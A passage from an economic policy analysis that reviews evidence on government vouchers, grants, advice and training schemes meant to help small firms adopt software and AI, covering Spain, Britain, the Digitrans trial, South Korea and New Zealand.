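|---|---|---|---|
| Use CRM software | 31% | 56% | Yes |
| Use enterprise resource planning software | 57% | 81% | Yes |
| Have IT security measures | 55% | 72% | Yes |
| Have a fast internet connection | 83% | 89% | No |
| Over half of staff use a device and the internet | 69% | 74% | No |
| Over a fifth of staff have a portable device | 68% | 75% | No |

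The gains of 5 to 7 points in the bottom three rows must have come from something other than the voucher, such as the general trend or firms' other purchases. The gains in the top three rows are three or four times as large, so the voucher very likely explains a good part of them. The comparison is crude because most firms already had fast internet, which left less room for improvement. It also doesn't separate purchases the voucher caused from those it brought forward by a year.

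Some of the answers are hard to believe. The share of firms with three to nine employees that said they sold online to other EU countries rose from 3% to almost 15%, an increase of about 600 firms in the sample. Yet only about 150 firms said the programme had brought them new customers elsewhere in Europe, and only 12% of the sample had used the voucher for an online shop. Perhaps some firms understood the question differently the second time.

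The evaluators also found in company accounts that average revenue rose by 18% between 2021 and 2023 at firms with 10 to 49 employees, and by 16% between 2022 and 2024 at smaller firms. Spain's economy grew by about as much in current euros over the same years, as it recovered from the pandemic and prices rose, so these figures don't show that users did better than other firms. The accounts data may also be unreliable, because average revenue rose by nearly the same amount in both evaluations even though 20% of firms increased their revenue in one and 70% did in the other.

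Users were happy with the service, and 90% of the larger firms and 82% of the smaller ones said they would apply again. This is a weak test of the service because it cost them almost nothing. It is more surprising that nearly one in five of the smaller firms would not apply again.

### How suppliers can capture the subsidy

Singapore's 80% grant gave firms little reason to bargain, and a voucher that covers the whole bill gives them none. If a web designer normally charges €1,200 for a basic site and the voucher covers up to €2,000, the designer can charge €2,000 and keep the extra €800, while the firm still gets the same site for free. In Britain, an £800 price increase would have cost the customer £400, so some customers would have gone to another supplier.

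Competition could limit this. Designers seeking the same customer can't compete on price, so they may offer a better website for the same €2,000. The firm then gets more for its voucher, but possibly more than it needs. A designer could also keep the extra money and spend some of it finding more customers, which would help explain how the scheme grew so fast.

A survey of users can't measure this kind of overcharging, because a firm that paid nothing has little reason to know the market price. Firms with 10 to 49 employees rated their suppliers about 4 out of 5, but they were rating the service, not its value for money. Invoices would be a much better source. If suppliers were charging the most the voucher allowed, a large share of invoices would be for exactly that amount, much as American firms' purchases clustered at the limit for their tax deduction. An auditor could also compare a supplier's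 prices for customers with and without a voucher.

The firms also struggled to judge what they were buying. About 65% of those with three to nine employees said they had trouble identifying which technology suited them, and two thirds said they had no time to plan. They needed independent advice, but many got their advice from the company selling them the technology. This may be why websites and social media were so popular. They are easy to sell to almost any firm, whereas process management software takes longer to set up and has to fit the way a firm works.

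The same arrangement makes fraud easier, because a customer who has put in little money has little reason to complain if the result is poor. British officials worried about this and responded with a scheme that few suppliers could join and few firms wanted. Spain accepted more of the risk in order to reach more firms. A middle course would be to make firms pay a small share of the price, so that they have some reason to check what they get.

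### Were small firms investing too little?

This assumes that small firms should have been buying more software. If they were right to hold back, like the joinery with its paper order book, high additionality makes the scheme worse, because it means the subsidy led more firms to buy software they were better off without.

The Spanish surveys offer some evidence that firms were held back by two of the problems that are supposed to justify a subsidy. Only 29% of firms with three to nine employees said they had enough money to adapt to changes in the market, and most struggled to choose between products. Process management software seems to have met a real need, since many firms with 10 to 49 employees adopted it and then used it every day.

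Other services look more like things that firms had sensibly done without. Only 12% of the smaller firms chose an online shop, even when the voucher would pay for it. Of those that did, 28% said it had become little or no part of their daily work, and half of these said they would first have to change other things in the business. Among firms that barely used their new website, 62% said it wasn't what they had expected or didn't suit their needs.

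Daily use doesn't prove that a service was worth its price either, because a firm will use free software that saves it €300 a year even if the software costs the state €2,000. The best test is whether firms keep paying once the voucher runs out. A firm that renews at full price was probably wrong to go without the software before, or couldn't afford to start. If most firms cancel, their owners were probably right that it wasn't worth the money.

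In Britain, an owner who hadn't used the voucher scheme told RSM they had wanted for five or six years to replace their firm's awkward CRM system. They had neither the time nor the money for something unproven, and said, "I would rather live with something I know." A half-price licence would have reduced the cost, but the owner would still have had to move the firm's records, retrain the staff and risk ending up with a worse system.

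## Studies that compare money with advice and training

If small firms hold back mainly because owners lack time or the product is unproven, governments would do better to pay for advice and training, either alongside software or instead of it, because a voucher fixes neither problem. The World Bank tested this in 2024 with a randomised trial in Bulgaria, Poland and Slovakia, in a project called Digitrans.

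### The Digitrans trial

The World Bank had mapped existing support in the three countries and found that it was mostly money. Firms had to choose their tools before they applied, even though many knew too little to choose well. In *Digitrans* (2024), a short brief on the project, the Bank argues that firms that adopt technology without building expertise get only "shallow digitalization".

Iwanowski (2024), in *The Impact of Financial and Complementary Support Instrument on MSME Digitalization*, registered the design publicly before the results came in, which makes it harder to report only the outcomes that turn out well. The trial was for firms with 5 to 35 employees that had operated for at least a year and used only basic digital tools. A computer assigned each firm at random to one of three groups:

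- a comparison group, which got only an automatic report showing how its use of technology compared with that of similar firms
- a voucher group, which got the report and up to €2,000 for software subscriptions or licences
- an advice group, which got the report, the €2,000 and eight weeks of advice and training on choosing tools and reorganising work around them

Iwanowski planned for 585 firms, and more than 200 took part in each country. More than 60% of them relied mainly on Excel or similar software, according to the World Bank's slides on the results, also titled *Digitrans*. Fewer than one in ten used AI in everyday work.

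The trial scored each firm's technology from 1 to 5 in several areas, such as sales, administration and quality control. In administration, handwritten records score 1, a spreadsheet 2, a mobile app or digital platform 3, specialised software 4, and a full enterprise resource planning system 5. Each firm got one score for the most advanced tool it had (adoption) and another for the tool it used most (usage). A firm that has bought accounting software but still does most of its books in Excel scores 4 for adoption and 2 for usage, a gap that a scheme would miss if it only counted purchases.

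The Bank describes the €2,000 voucher's effects on both scores as modest, and adding advice doubled those effects. About 70% of the advice group used sophisticated tools in three or more areas of the business, compared with 57% of the voucher group. With around 200 firms in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from 4 to 22 points. Firms in the advice group were also more likely to have changed how they organised their work.

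When a firm moves from Excel to specialised software in one of the eight areas that Iwanowski lists, its average score rises by 0.25. The smallest effect that the trial could reliably detect was 0.15, equivalent to six firms in ten making one such change. Even an effect twice that size, a little more than one change per firm, would leave most of a typical firm's work as it was.

Boyko Takov, who runs the Bulgarian agency that helped carry out the trial, makes a bigger claim in *True digital transformation goes beyond simply investing in technology*. He writes that firms with the full package increased their use of digital tools by a factor of 2.5. That can't mean the usage score, because Iwanowski's figures imply an average of about 2.1 at the start, and 2.5 times that is more than the maximum of 5. The 2.5 may be the ratio of the package's effect to that of the voucher alone, which would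 roughly fit the Bank's "doubles".

Takov's account of how firms spent their money is more useful, though Takov is not a neutral source. Firms with only the voucher tended to spend the €2,000 and stop, while firms with advice often added money of their own. Since the firms with advice could often find extra cash once somebody had helped them choose a product, a shortage of cash was probably not the main thing stopping them.

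Firms may also have spent more because an adviser whose job is to help them go digital will tend to recommend digital tools, and some owners will buy tools that aren't worth the money. More spending is a good result only if the tools earn back their cost, and the trial is unlikely to show whether they do. It could reliably detect only a productivity gain of 27% or more, or a 15% rise in employment. Singapore's evaluators estimated that software grants raised productivity by about 3%. If the true gain in the Digitrans countries is similar, the trial will most likely find no significant effect.

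The study also can't show whether advice would work without money, since no group got advice alone. The support was due to finish at the end of December 2024, and the World Bank's *Conference Enhancing Digitalization of Firms in Slovakia* (2025) said the results would be presented on 11 March. Results published within about ten weeks can show whether firms bought software, but not whether they renewed it or whether the comparison group caught up. The study's registered end date is December 2026, so later surveys could answer both questions.

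A subsidy larger than a €2,000 voucher might do more. A trial in north-east Romania is testing this with grants of up to €100,000, of which the firm pays 10%. Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Transformation of SMEs*, are comparing 519 randomly chosen firms that they invited to apply with 519 that they did not invite. The grant covers hardware, software, websites and AI. The trial does not test money alone, because each applicant must first get a feasibility study from an IT consultant or a European digital innovation hub. It runs until July 2027.

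### Free guidance that few firms used

A website can provide advice for less money than eight weeks of personal support. Be the Business, a British non-profit, built a free site to help small firms choose and install five kinds of software, including accounting and customer records. It had checklists, case studies from other small firms and a tool for making an action plan. Lloyds Bank staff who looked after business customers were to recommend the site by email and then discuss it for about ten minutes by phone.

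The Behavioural Insights Team's evaluation, *Be the Business Digital* (2022), started out as a randomised trial. The team needed at least 100 bank managers and 500 firms but got only 43 managers and 160 firms, so it gave up on random assignment and surveyed the customers before and after instead. It also paid firms on a market research panel to answer the same surveys, as a comparison group. Four in five of the bank's customers then dropped out, leaving 31 to compare with 181 panel firms.

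The programme appeared to reduce software adoption. The bank's customers adopted an average of 0.74 new types of software in the three months before the first survey and 0.29 in the three months before the second. They had taken about six of 15 possible steps towards adopting software, such as comparing products, before the programme and two fewer afterwards. The number of steps fell by 1.7 more than it did among the panel firms.

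The evaluators don't believe the programme caused the fall, and they are surely right. The bank had told its managers to consider approaching customers who were interested in software, and before the programme started these firms had already taken nearly twice as many steps as the panel firms. Many had probably just chosen a system and had no reason to choose another three months later.

Only about three of the 31 firms (10%) said they had used the site. If all three had bought a new type of software because of it, the average number of types used per firm would have risen by 0.1, far too little to detect in so small a sample. The study therefore provides almost no evidence on whether the guidance was any good, but it does show how hard it is to get owners to look at free guidance, even when their own bank recommends it. Some owners said the guidance wasn't relevant to them, and others said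 they were too busy. The bank's managers also lacked time, and some didn't feel qualified to advise on software.

The evaluators advised against rolling the programme out further without fundamental changes. They suggested light general guidance for small or new firms, and personal help for bigger, established firms when they are thinking of changing their software. Most customers in this project were established firms, since the participating managers looked after firms with revenue of £3 million to £25 million.

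### Local workshops

In *Promoting Digitalization Through Information Dissemination*, Gao, Marchica and Petry report a far better result from another programme that gave firms no money. In 2014 the UK government set up a £2 million Challenge Fund to teach small firms about doing business online. Local partnerships of businesses and councils bid for the money, and 22 of England's 39 won some. The winners spent it on workshops run by technology experts and events where firms could meet suppliers.

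The three economists used difference-in-differences to compare firms in the areas that won with similar firms in the areas that didn't. They paired firms by size, age, industry, growth prospects and access to finance, and kept only firms that had no website before the programme. The final sample had 20,860 firms. Their data on technology use came from a commercial database that regularly records which technologies each website runs on, so the results don't depend on owners' memories or cooperation.

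From 2015 to 2019, firms in the funded areas were about 3 percentage points more likely to have a website, and their sites used about 7% more kinds of technology. The economists estimate that 34% of firms in those areas went to a workshop, which implies that the share with a website rose by about 9 points among firms that took part.

Funded areas may have been more promising places to begin with, and the economists checked for this in several ways. Before the funding, the two sets of areas looked similar in broadband use and economic strength, and their firms had been on similar paths. The result also held when they compared only firms close to the border between a funded area and an unfunded one. Within the funded areas, small firms built websites faster than larger firms that also started without one. The effect on websites is therefore fairly believable, although the participation rate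 looks high. £2 million is about £91,000 per funded area. England has roughly a million small employers, so reaching a third of those in each area would have meant spending around £10 per firm. If fewer firms took part, the effect on each of them must have been larger than 9 points.

The estimated effects on business performance are much harder to accept. Revenue was 3% higher at firms in the funded areas, and value added per employee was 5% higher. But only about 3 firms in 100 got a website because of the programme, so if the extra revenue came from new websites, each of those firms would have had to double its sales. The economists put the gain at £34,353 per firm. If half the sample was in funded areas, the gain for those firms alone would be about £360 million, or 180 times the cost of the programme. Some owners may have learned other useful things at the workshops, and some firms will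 have won customers from rivals, but it seems more likely that the funded areas were doing better after 2014 for reasons unrelated to the workshops.

The study also tested whether a lack of money was the obstacle. Firms that found it hard to raise finance responded to the programme about as much as firms that found it easy. This makes sense for a basic website, which a firm can set up cheaply once the owner knows it is worth having. The result is weaker evidence about a system that costs £10,000 and takes months to install.

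### A management course

Help to Grow: Management, the sister scheme of Britain's failed software voucher, teaches owners and senior managers to run their firms better. It takes about 50 hours over 12 weeks, with classes at a business school and up to ten hours with a mentor. One of the 12 modules covers digital technology. Participants pay £750 and the government pays the rest.

*Evaluation of Help to Grow: Management Phase 1* (Ipsos and the Institute for Employment Studies, 2026), the final evaluation of the first four years, used official business records to compare participants' firms with similar firms. Participants' firms were more likely to survive, but the evaluators found no statistically significant effect on growth or productivity. The records ended in March 2023, less than two years after the first courses, and the evaluators say such effects usually take at least five years to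 appear.

Some of the difference in survival would have appeared without the course, because an owner who expects to close within the year is unlikely to sign up for 12 weeks of classes. Business records don't show what owners expect, so the comparison can't account for this. The course may still have helped, as graduates were more confident than similar managers that their firm could cope with change. But people who finish a course are inclined to report confidence whether or not it helped them.

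These studies include little evidence about technology. Participants who completed a growth plan were more likely to report that their firm had made progress in adopting digital tools, but the owners who finished their plans were probably the keenest to change anyway.

The government first hoped to train 30,000 leaders in three years. In 2022 it cut the target to 10,000 because demand was too low, and 9,847 leaders had taken part by March 2025. Price doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since most graduates said they would have paid between £1,000 and £2,499. Dropouts mostly blamed a lack of time, and 61% of them said they would like to finish later. Participants rated the mentoring highest, but only a third used all ten hours of it.

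### Vouchers that pay for expert help

Innovation vouchers fall between money and advice, because firms can spend them only on outside experts. Researchers have also tested them better than other vouchers. Several governments have had more applicants than money, so they chose recipients by lottery.

In 2004 the Dutch government held a lottery for vouchers worth up to €7,500, which small firms could spend on research by a university or another public institute. Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg, writing for the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau, compared the winners with the losers. Out of every ten vouchers, eight paid for a project the firm would not otherwise have commissioned, one paid for a project that would have happened anyway, and one went unused. Deadweight was therefore only about 11% of the vouchers used.

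Britain's Creative Credits trial, which began in the Manchester area in 2009, gave randomly chosen small firms £4,000 towards a project with a creative business, such as a design or web company. Each firm had to add at least £1,000. Bakhshi and colleagues found that the credit raised a firm's chance of starting a project with a creative business it had never worked with before by at least 84%. Six months after the projects ended, firms that received the credit reported more innovation and faster sales growth than unsuccessful applicants. After a year the differences were no longer statistically significant.

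So money can change what firms do, with much less deadweight than in most schemes for software or machinery. This is probably because very few small firms hire a university researcher on their own, whereas many were already going to buy accounting software or a website. The Manchester result also shows that a voucher can mostly pay for projects that firms would not otherwise have done and still bring no lasting benefit.

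*Subsidized R&D Collaboration* (Kleine, Heite and Rosendahl Huber, 2022) describes a larger British lottery in 2015 that offered firms up to £5,000 for the same sort of help. The scheme covered every industry, and firms could hire experts from places such as universities. Of the 1,463 eligible applicants, 1,107 won a voucher, but a third of the winners never used theirs. This seems to be a common problem, as two in five firms let their Help to Grow: Digital vouchers lapse. Even when a subsidy covers part of the bill, the owner still has to find an expert, define the project and make time for it.

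Brackin and colleagues (2025), in *The effectiveness of public support for high-potential businesses*, have registered a plan to follow these firms for four years after the award, using official data on sales, jobs and productivity. The smallest effect on sales they can reliably detect is about £355,000 per firm over five years, or £71,000 a year, which is a large effect to expect from a £5,000 voucher. The vouchers may therefore have paid for themselves many times over even if the researchers find no difference.

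Their second aim, which may matter more for judging other subsidies, is to estimate the effect with methods that don't use the lottery and check how far the results differ from the lottery estimate. Most evidence on software grants and machinery credits comes from such methods, so the comparison would give some idea of how far to trust it.

### Which barrier, and what it costs to remove

The studies don't all point to the same obstacle.

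| Programme | What firms got | Barrier it points to | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitrans | €2,000, with or without eight weeks of advice | Know-how, more than price | Early results, and no group with advice alone |
| Be the Business | A free website and a short phone call | Time and attention | Only 31 firms, of which about three used the site |
| Challenge Fund | Free workshops | Not knowing what a website could do | Revenue gains look too large |
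| Help to Grow: Management | A 12-week course for £750 | Time | Less than two years of data |
| Dutch and Manchester vouchers | Up to €7,500 or £4,000 for outside experts | Price, for a first project | Gains in Manchester faded within a year |

Price clearly matters for some purchases, since lottery winners commissioned projects that losers did not. For ordinary software, the best evidence is Digitrans, where money alone did little. Vouchers and advice websites do little for an owner who is short of time, and a long course makes the shortage worse.

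The usual objection to advice is that it costs too much per firm to offer widely. Whether it does depends partly on how many more firms adopt because of it. Suppose that giving 100 firms a €2,000 voucher each leads 10 of them to adopt a technology they would otherwise have gone without, and that adding advice raises this to 20. The voucher alone costs €20,000 per extra adopter. The voucher and advice together cost the same per extra adopter if the advice costs €2,000 per firm, €15,000 if it costs €1,000, and €30,000 if it costs €4,000. So when advice doubles the effect, it is worth adding only if it costs less than the voucher, unless it also makes firms use the technology more or keep it longer.

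Eight weeks of advice could cost less than that. An adviser who helps ten firms at a time, in five rounds a year, can reach 50 firms. If the adviser costs €60,000 a year, that is €1,200 per firm. Reaching 500,000 firms in three years, roughly what Spain did with Kit Digital, would take about 3,300 advisers and €600 million, a fifth of that programme's budget. Management courses can cost more. The government plans to spend £223 million on training 30,000 leaders, or about £7,400 each.

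The harder problem is finding enough good advisers and enough willing owners. A trial can choose its advisers carefully, but a national scheme has to hire thousands, and some will know little about a particular trade. The Slovak government planned to build the Digitrans package into its national support for small firms, which would test whether the advice stays as good on a larger scale. Help to Grow: Management reached about twelve times as many firms as the British software voucher, but only a third of its original target. The firms in Digitrans had volunteered, so the doubling applies to owners who were willing to give up some of their time for eight weeks.

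## Schemes that subsidise AI itself

Governments that pay small firms to adopt AI usually offer advice, training or technical help along with the money. These schemes are much smaller than the software programmes in Singapore and Spain. Only South Korea's has run long enough for researchers to estimate its effect on firms' sales and jobs, and their estimates are weaker than they first appear.

### What governments pay for

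South Korea began issuing AI vouchers in 2020. A firm chooses an AI supplier from an official register, the two apply together, and the state pays up to 80% of the project's cost. The usual ceiling is KRW 200 million, about US$138,500, according to the OECD's *Korea's AI Voucher Programme*. A small firm can cover part of its own share in kind, typically with staff time, which can cut its cash payment to 2–5% of the cost. It could get a KRW 250 million system for as little as KRW 5 million in cash. Very small firms can pay nothing if a supplier applies on behalf of at least ten of them.

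The programme funded 1,033 projects in its first four years, at an average of about KRW 275 million (US$190,000) each. The government then cut the programme's budget from a peak of KRW 98 billion in 2022 to KRW 27.6 billion in 2025, arguing that it had largely achieved its aim of creating a market for AI.

Singapore's 100 Experiments programme is for firms whose problem no existing product solves. A company proposes a specific use for AI, and a team of engineers and researchers spends about six months building a working prototype. The state pays a large part of the cost, and the company then decides whether to adopt the prototype. Firms that want a ready-made tool can turn to SMEs Go Digital, through which Singapore offers grants for approved software.

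One of the UK's two new schemes is a £200 million fund, launched in June 2026, to help businesses learn about and adopt AI (Computer Weekly, *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption*, 2026). Half of the money will expand BridgeAI, which puts businesses in touch with AI experts and training. Another £53 million is for new initiatives, including more "Tech Towns" like Barnsley, which plans to use AI in public services and business support (SMEweb, *Government announces £200 million in funding to help businesses adopt AI*). The whole fund comes to about £140 for each of Britain's 1.4 million or so employers, or enough for roughly 1,400 projects the size of the Korean ones.

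The second British scheme relies on companies' money. In December 2026 the government launched an "accelerator" in which 17 technology and finance companies offer small firms discounts, training and advice. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026) lists the offers:

- Xero takes 95% off its accounting software for six months.
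- Intuit takes 75% off QuickBooks, a rival product with AI features, for a year.
- BT halves the price of an AI receptionist, which answers customers' calls, for six months.
- eBay gives participants in an existing training programme six more months of free ChatGPT Enterprise.
- Microsoft offers free AI coaching and a 30-day plan for adopting it.

New Zealand's AI Advisory Pilot pays part of the cost of getting expert advice, writing an AI plan and carrying it out, up to NZ$15,000 per firm. About 150 firms joined after it opened in January 2026, and the government has since added 120 places and extended it to June 2027 (New Zealand Government's *Government extends AI support for small businesses* (2026)). The government also helped about 650 firms pay for AI courses in the year to June 2026.

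The table compares the reach of these schemes with the number of small businesses in each country. Most of these businesses have no employees. The table also includes an earlier British fund for AI training, which closed in 2025.

| Scheme | Support per firm | Firms | Share of small businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI vouchers, 2020 to 2023 | Up to 80% of a project | About 1,030 projects | About 0.01% of 8 million |
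| UK, AI training fund, 2024 to 2025 | Half the cost of a course | 181 | 0.03% of 568,000 eligible |
| New Zealand, AI Advisory Pilot | Up to NZ$15,000 | 270 places | 0.045% of 600,000 |
| UK, accelerator, from December 2026 | Companies' discounts and training | "Tens of thousands" planned | Roughly 0.5% to 1.5% of 5.7 million |

Even if every supported firm would otherwise have gone without AI, none of the first three schemes could have raised adoption by as much as 0.05 percentage points. The share of firms each scheme supported would be several times larger if only employers were counted, but still very small. The accelerator could reach more firms, but many will only attend a webinar.

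### What Korean researchers found

The Gyeonggi Research Institute, a provincial think tank in South Korea, compared voucher recipients with other firms before and after the scheme. According to the OECD's summary of the study, recipients' sales grew by about 30% more and employment by about 6 percentage points more. Both gains lasted at least three years and came mostly from services and distribution rather than manufacturing. Productivity improved only after a year or two.

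The OECD calls this evidence "robust", but a 30% rise in sales is very large. Officials chose recipients partly for their readiness and commitment to going digital, so they were picking firms likely to grow anyway. The comparison firms came from a database of companies with their own research laboratories, which probably makes them a better match than ordinary small firms, but they hadn't necessarily applied for a voucher or planned any new investment. The researchers also warn that early adopters tend to be more innovative. The OECD argues that having sales data back to 2001 reduces this problem, but the data can't rule out that a growth spurt led a firm to apply.

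Research on AI adopters in general also suggests caution. *How many Years Does It Take for AI Adopting Firms* (Nam, 2025), a preliminary paper on South Korean firms, finds that adopters are much more productive than other firms, but that the gap shrinks over time and becomes statistically insignificant once Nam accounts for the firms' characteristics. *사업체의 AI 도입 현황 및 영향에 대한 탐색적 분석* (Kim, 2026), an analysis for the Korea Labor Institute, finds that sales per worker grew more slowly at adopters than at other workplaces in 2023, just after adoption. Neither study is about vouchers, but if adopting AI doesn't visibly raise productivity in the wider economy, voucher recipients' faster growth probably has other causes too.

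The agency that runs the vouchers reports far bigger gains. It says productivity rose by 37.6% among firms supported in 2020 and by 45% among those supported in 2023, and defect rates fell by more than 40% in every year. The OECD describes no comparison group for these numbers. They are also hard to reconcile with the institute's finding that productivity took a year or more to improve, since a voucher project lasts about seven months. Even if the agency's count of 864 new jobs by 2023 is right, the scheme spent about KRW 330 million (US$228,000) of public money per job.

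South Korea could have made a much better comparison by using its unsuccessful applicants. In 2021 and 2022 it received 2,605 applications and funded 557 projects, so more than 2,000 applications were unsuccessful, some of them only narrowly.

Choi and Lee (2023), in *The Impact of Voucher Support on Economic Performance for AI Companies*, studied the companies that sell AI, not the firms that buy it. They matched 217 selected suppliers with 125 rejected applicants that had similar finances in 2019, then compared their growth up to 2021. Selected suppliers' sales rose by KRW 436 million more, their wage bills by KRW 133 million more and their assets by KRW 873 million more. Their profits fell by about KRW 232 million relative to those of rejected applicants, though the evidence for that is weaker.

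Much of the extra revenue was the subsidy itself. The programme had a budget of KRW 56 billion in 2021, and 265 suppliers were selected in 2020 or 2021, so it could have paid each of them about KRW 211 million that year. That is nearly half of the extra sales, before counting what customers paid. The programme was meant to create a market, but the study doesn't show whether suppliers could win customers without vouchers. The OECD points to growth in registered suppliers, from 553 in 2020 to more than 2,000 in 2023. But there were only 251 projects in 2023, so at most about one supplier in eight could have had one.

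None of the Korean studies estimates deadweight. It may well be low, since few small firms would spend KRW 250 million on AI without a subsidy. But because the state pays up to 80% of the cost, low deadweight wouldn't show that the projects were worth the money.

### A British trial that ran out of applicants

Britain's Flexible AI Upskilling Fund paid half the cost of AI training for small firms in professional and business services, such as accountants and consultants. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected 4,000 firms to apply and planned to fund a random half of them, so that it could compare them with the applicants it turned down.

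Only 553 firms applied to DSIT's Flexible AI Upskilling Fund, even after the department kept applications open for six extra weeks. It abandoned its plan to choose firms by lottery and approved 327 of them, but just 181 went on to claim. They received £381,096, or 5% of the £7.4 million budget, an average of about £2,100 each. Ipsos's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026), carried out for DSIT, gives several reasons for the low take-up. Firms had to find an accredited course themselves, and some couldn't. Smaller firms thought the form took too long for such a small grant, and some owners couldn't afford their half of the cost. Early applicants waited so long for a decision that some of the courses were no longer available.

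The fund also seems to have paid for a lot of training that would have happened without it. Of the 73 successful applicants that answered a survey, 84% already had AI in their business plans and 44% had paid for AI training in the previous year. Most of the employees surveyed had received other AI training in the previous 12 months, and about half used AI every day. Ipsos concludes that the fund reached many firms that were already committed to training their staff in AI.

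DSIT dropped the lottery because there were too few firms to detect an effect. That is right for productivity, because it varies a lot from firm to firm and 44% of the approved firms had asked for courses of a week or less. But the lottery could still have measured deadweight, the training that firms would have done without the grant. With about 275 winners and 275 losers, researchers could reliably detect a gap of about 12 percentage points in the share of firms that trained their staff. If 55% of winners used the grant and half of those would have trained staff anyway, the gap would be about 27 points. Officials would have needed an answer from nearly every applicant, but only 22% of successful applicants replied to the survey. They could have made replying a condition of applying.

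DSIT now plans to link the 181 firms to official data on output and productivity. A matched comparison is likely to show these firms doing well, but they were already keen on AI, so it will be hard to say how much of that came from the training.

### Whether anyone will be able to measure the newer schemes

The accelerator will be the hardest to evaluate. Firms can take up an offer without applying to the government, so there may be no list of firms that wanted help and didn't get it. Software companies also commonly discount the first few months for new customers, so some firms may get roughly the deal they would have got anyway. But the 17 companies will know how many customers keep paying once the discount ends, which most of the earlier evaluators didn't know. The government could also write to a random sample of small firms about the offers and compare their later sign-ups with those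 of firms that got no letter.

New Zealand could have chosen the firms for its 120 extra places by lottery. Comparing 120 winners with 120 losers would have been enough to detect a rise of about 18 percentage points in the share of firms using AI in their core work. A rise that large is plausible for a scheme that pays for both a plan and its implementation, but 240 firms would be far too few to show a gain in sales.

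Each company in Singapore's 100 Experiments decides at the end whether to adopt what the engineers built, and these decisions help test the programme. If most decline, the programme has paid for research rather than adoption. If they adopt the prototype and keep paying to run it, it was probably worth something to them. Neither outcome would show what the companies would have done without the programme.

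The Romanian trial has the best design, because it invited firms at random. But its grants cover AI along with other technology, so it can't show whether AI in particular needed a subsidy.

### Does the price matter?

Many AI tools cost little or nothing to try, so a subsidy has little effect on whether an owner tries AI. In DSIT's survey, 74% of successful applicants already used publicly available tools such as ChatGPT. A subsidy might affect how many staff get a paid version, or whether the firm connects AI to its own records.

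An accountancy practice with ten staff might pay £20 a month per person for an AI assistant, or £2,400 a year. If each person spends 20 hours learning to use it and checking its work, that costs £5,000 at £25 an hour. A consultant who takes five days to connect it safely to the firm's client records, at £600 a day, costs another £3,000. These figures are invented but reasonable, and they bring the first-year cost to £10,400, of which subscriptions make up less than a quarter.

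A voucher for half the cost of the subscriptions would save the firm £1,200, or about 12% of the first year's cost. A subsidy that paid for the consultant would save 29%. Neither would reduce the largest cost, which is the staff's time. Korea's scheme lets a firm count in-kind contributions toward its share, but that only reduces the cash it must pay.

Temporary discounts also save less than they seem to. Over three years at a constant list price, Xero's 95% discount for six months saves a firm about 16%. Intuit's 75% discount for a year saves 25%, and BT's half-price offer on its receptionist saves 8%. These discounts don't reduce the cost of moving the accounts to a new system. A discount may still help an owner who is unsure whether a product works by making it cheaper to try, but many software companies already offer free trials.

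Small firms also report barriers to using AI that a subscription discount doesn't address. Among successful applicants to DSIT's fund, 63% named gaps in skills and knowledge as a barrier, and 49% had no clear use for AI. *BT and Small Business Britain extend AI push as accelerator launches* (Young, 2026) describes research for BT and the campaign group Small Business Britain in which 63% of small firms named data privacy and security as their biggest worry about AI. Nearly half said they would be more likely to adopt AI or improve their cybersecurity if they saw other small businesses doing so successfully.

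But when Ipsos asked what might stop firms benefiting from their training, the most common answer was the cost of adopting AI, ahead of not knowing where to find a suitable product. That makes sense if owners are thinking of the whole £10,400 and not just the £2,400. Price will also matter more for firms that want AI to handle a large share of their work, because suppliers often charge for heavy use by volume. There is therefore a better case for subsidising set-up and integration than for subsidising subscriptions.

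### The case for guiding firms

Bellomarini and colleagues at the Bank of Italy prefer guidance to poorly targeted subsidies. Their full argument, in the Italian text of *L’adozione dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), starts from the idea that one firm's gain from AI can depend on how many others use it. If few furniture makers use AI, no software company will build a tool for them, and without the tool few of them will use AI. Each owner may be sensible to wait even though all of them would gain by adopting it together.

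The economists describe the result as a "missing middle". A furniture maker can subscribe to a general chatbot, and a large manufacturer can commission its own system, but few products in between can read an order and work out what to cut. Vouchers won't create such products quickly, and if a few suppliers dominate the market, they may raise their prices. So Bellomarini and colleagues want the state to give firms technical advice, help specialist suppliers grow, set common standards for data and open public computing centres to business. Only 5% of the computing power of Leonardo, Italy's main public supercomputer, went to industrial projects in 2024.

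The argument is reasonable, but the paper has little direct evidence for it. Its statistical analysis follows about 900 Italian firms from 2022 to 2026 and finds no effect of adopting AI on revenue per worker, jobs or investment. The paper suggests this may be because too little time has passed. If AI doesn't yet pay off, that weakens the case for an adviser who persuades firms to adopt it as much as it weakens the case for a voucher.

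The paper also cites a study by Schivardi and Schmitz of why southern Europe gained so little from earlier information technology. In the study's simulations, subsidies for technology or education didn't close the productivity gap with Germany, but better management did. This supports the paper's emphasis on organisation, although the result comes from a model, not from a real scheme.

The paper otherwise relies on examples from countries that are ahead in AI use, such as Denmark, Finland and Singapore. Denmark has the EU's highest share of firms using AI, as well as advisory centres and a coordinated national strategy. But it also subsidises small firms directly through its SMV:Digital programme, which gives grants for consultants and technology and supported more than 7,000 projects from 2018 to 2025. About 92% of Danish small and medium-sized firms already had at least basic digital technology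 in 2025, which may explain more of Denmark's lead than any AI policy does.

The best evidence for guidance comes from outside the paper. In the Digitrans trial, advice doubled the effect of a €2,000 voucher. The paper's most useful evidence is an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, in which telling managers of Italian firms how many similar firms had adopted advanced technologies changed their own plans to adopt. Providing this information costs very little. But the experiment measured plans rather than adoption, and most British owners who said they wanted software didn't use a half-price voucher to buy it.

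The economists do recommend grants or vouchers for specialised AI applications and pilot projects, ideally with technical experts assessing each one. South Korea's vouchers are close to this. Because experts can assess only a few hundred projects a year, such a selective scheme can't reach many firms directly, though it may create useful examples and some better products.

### The case for an EU voucher

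DIGITAL SME wants the EU to fund vouchers for digital technology in every member state, and to favour products under European legal and operational control. It represents small digital companies, which would be among the suppliers. It argues that national vouchers have already worked and only need to be larger.

Most of the evidence in DIGITAL SME's report comes from recipients' own assessments of a service they got for free. In Spain, 65% of participating firms reported that the vouchers made a medium or high contribution to their productivity, and 72% reported better internal processes. The report's opening summary gives 72% as a result "across these schemes", covering eight countries and three kinds of improvement, but the only 72% in the main text is the Spanish figure for processes. For Singapore, the summary gives the gain for micro firms rather than the smaller average gain.

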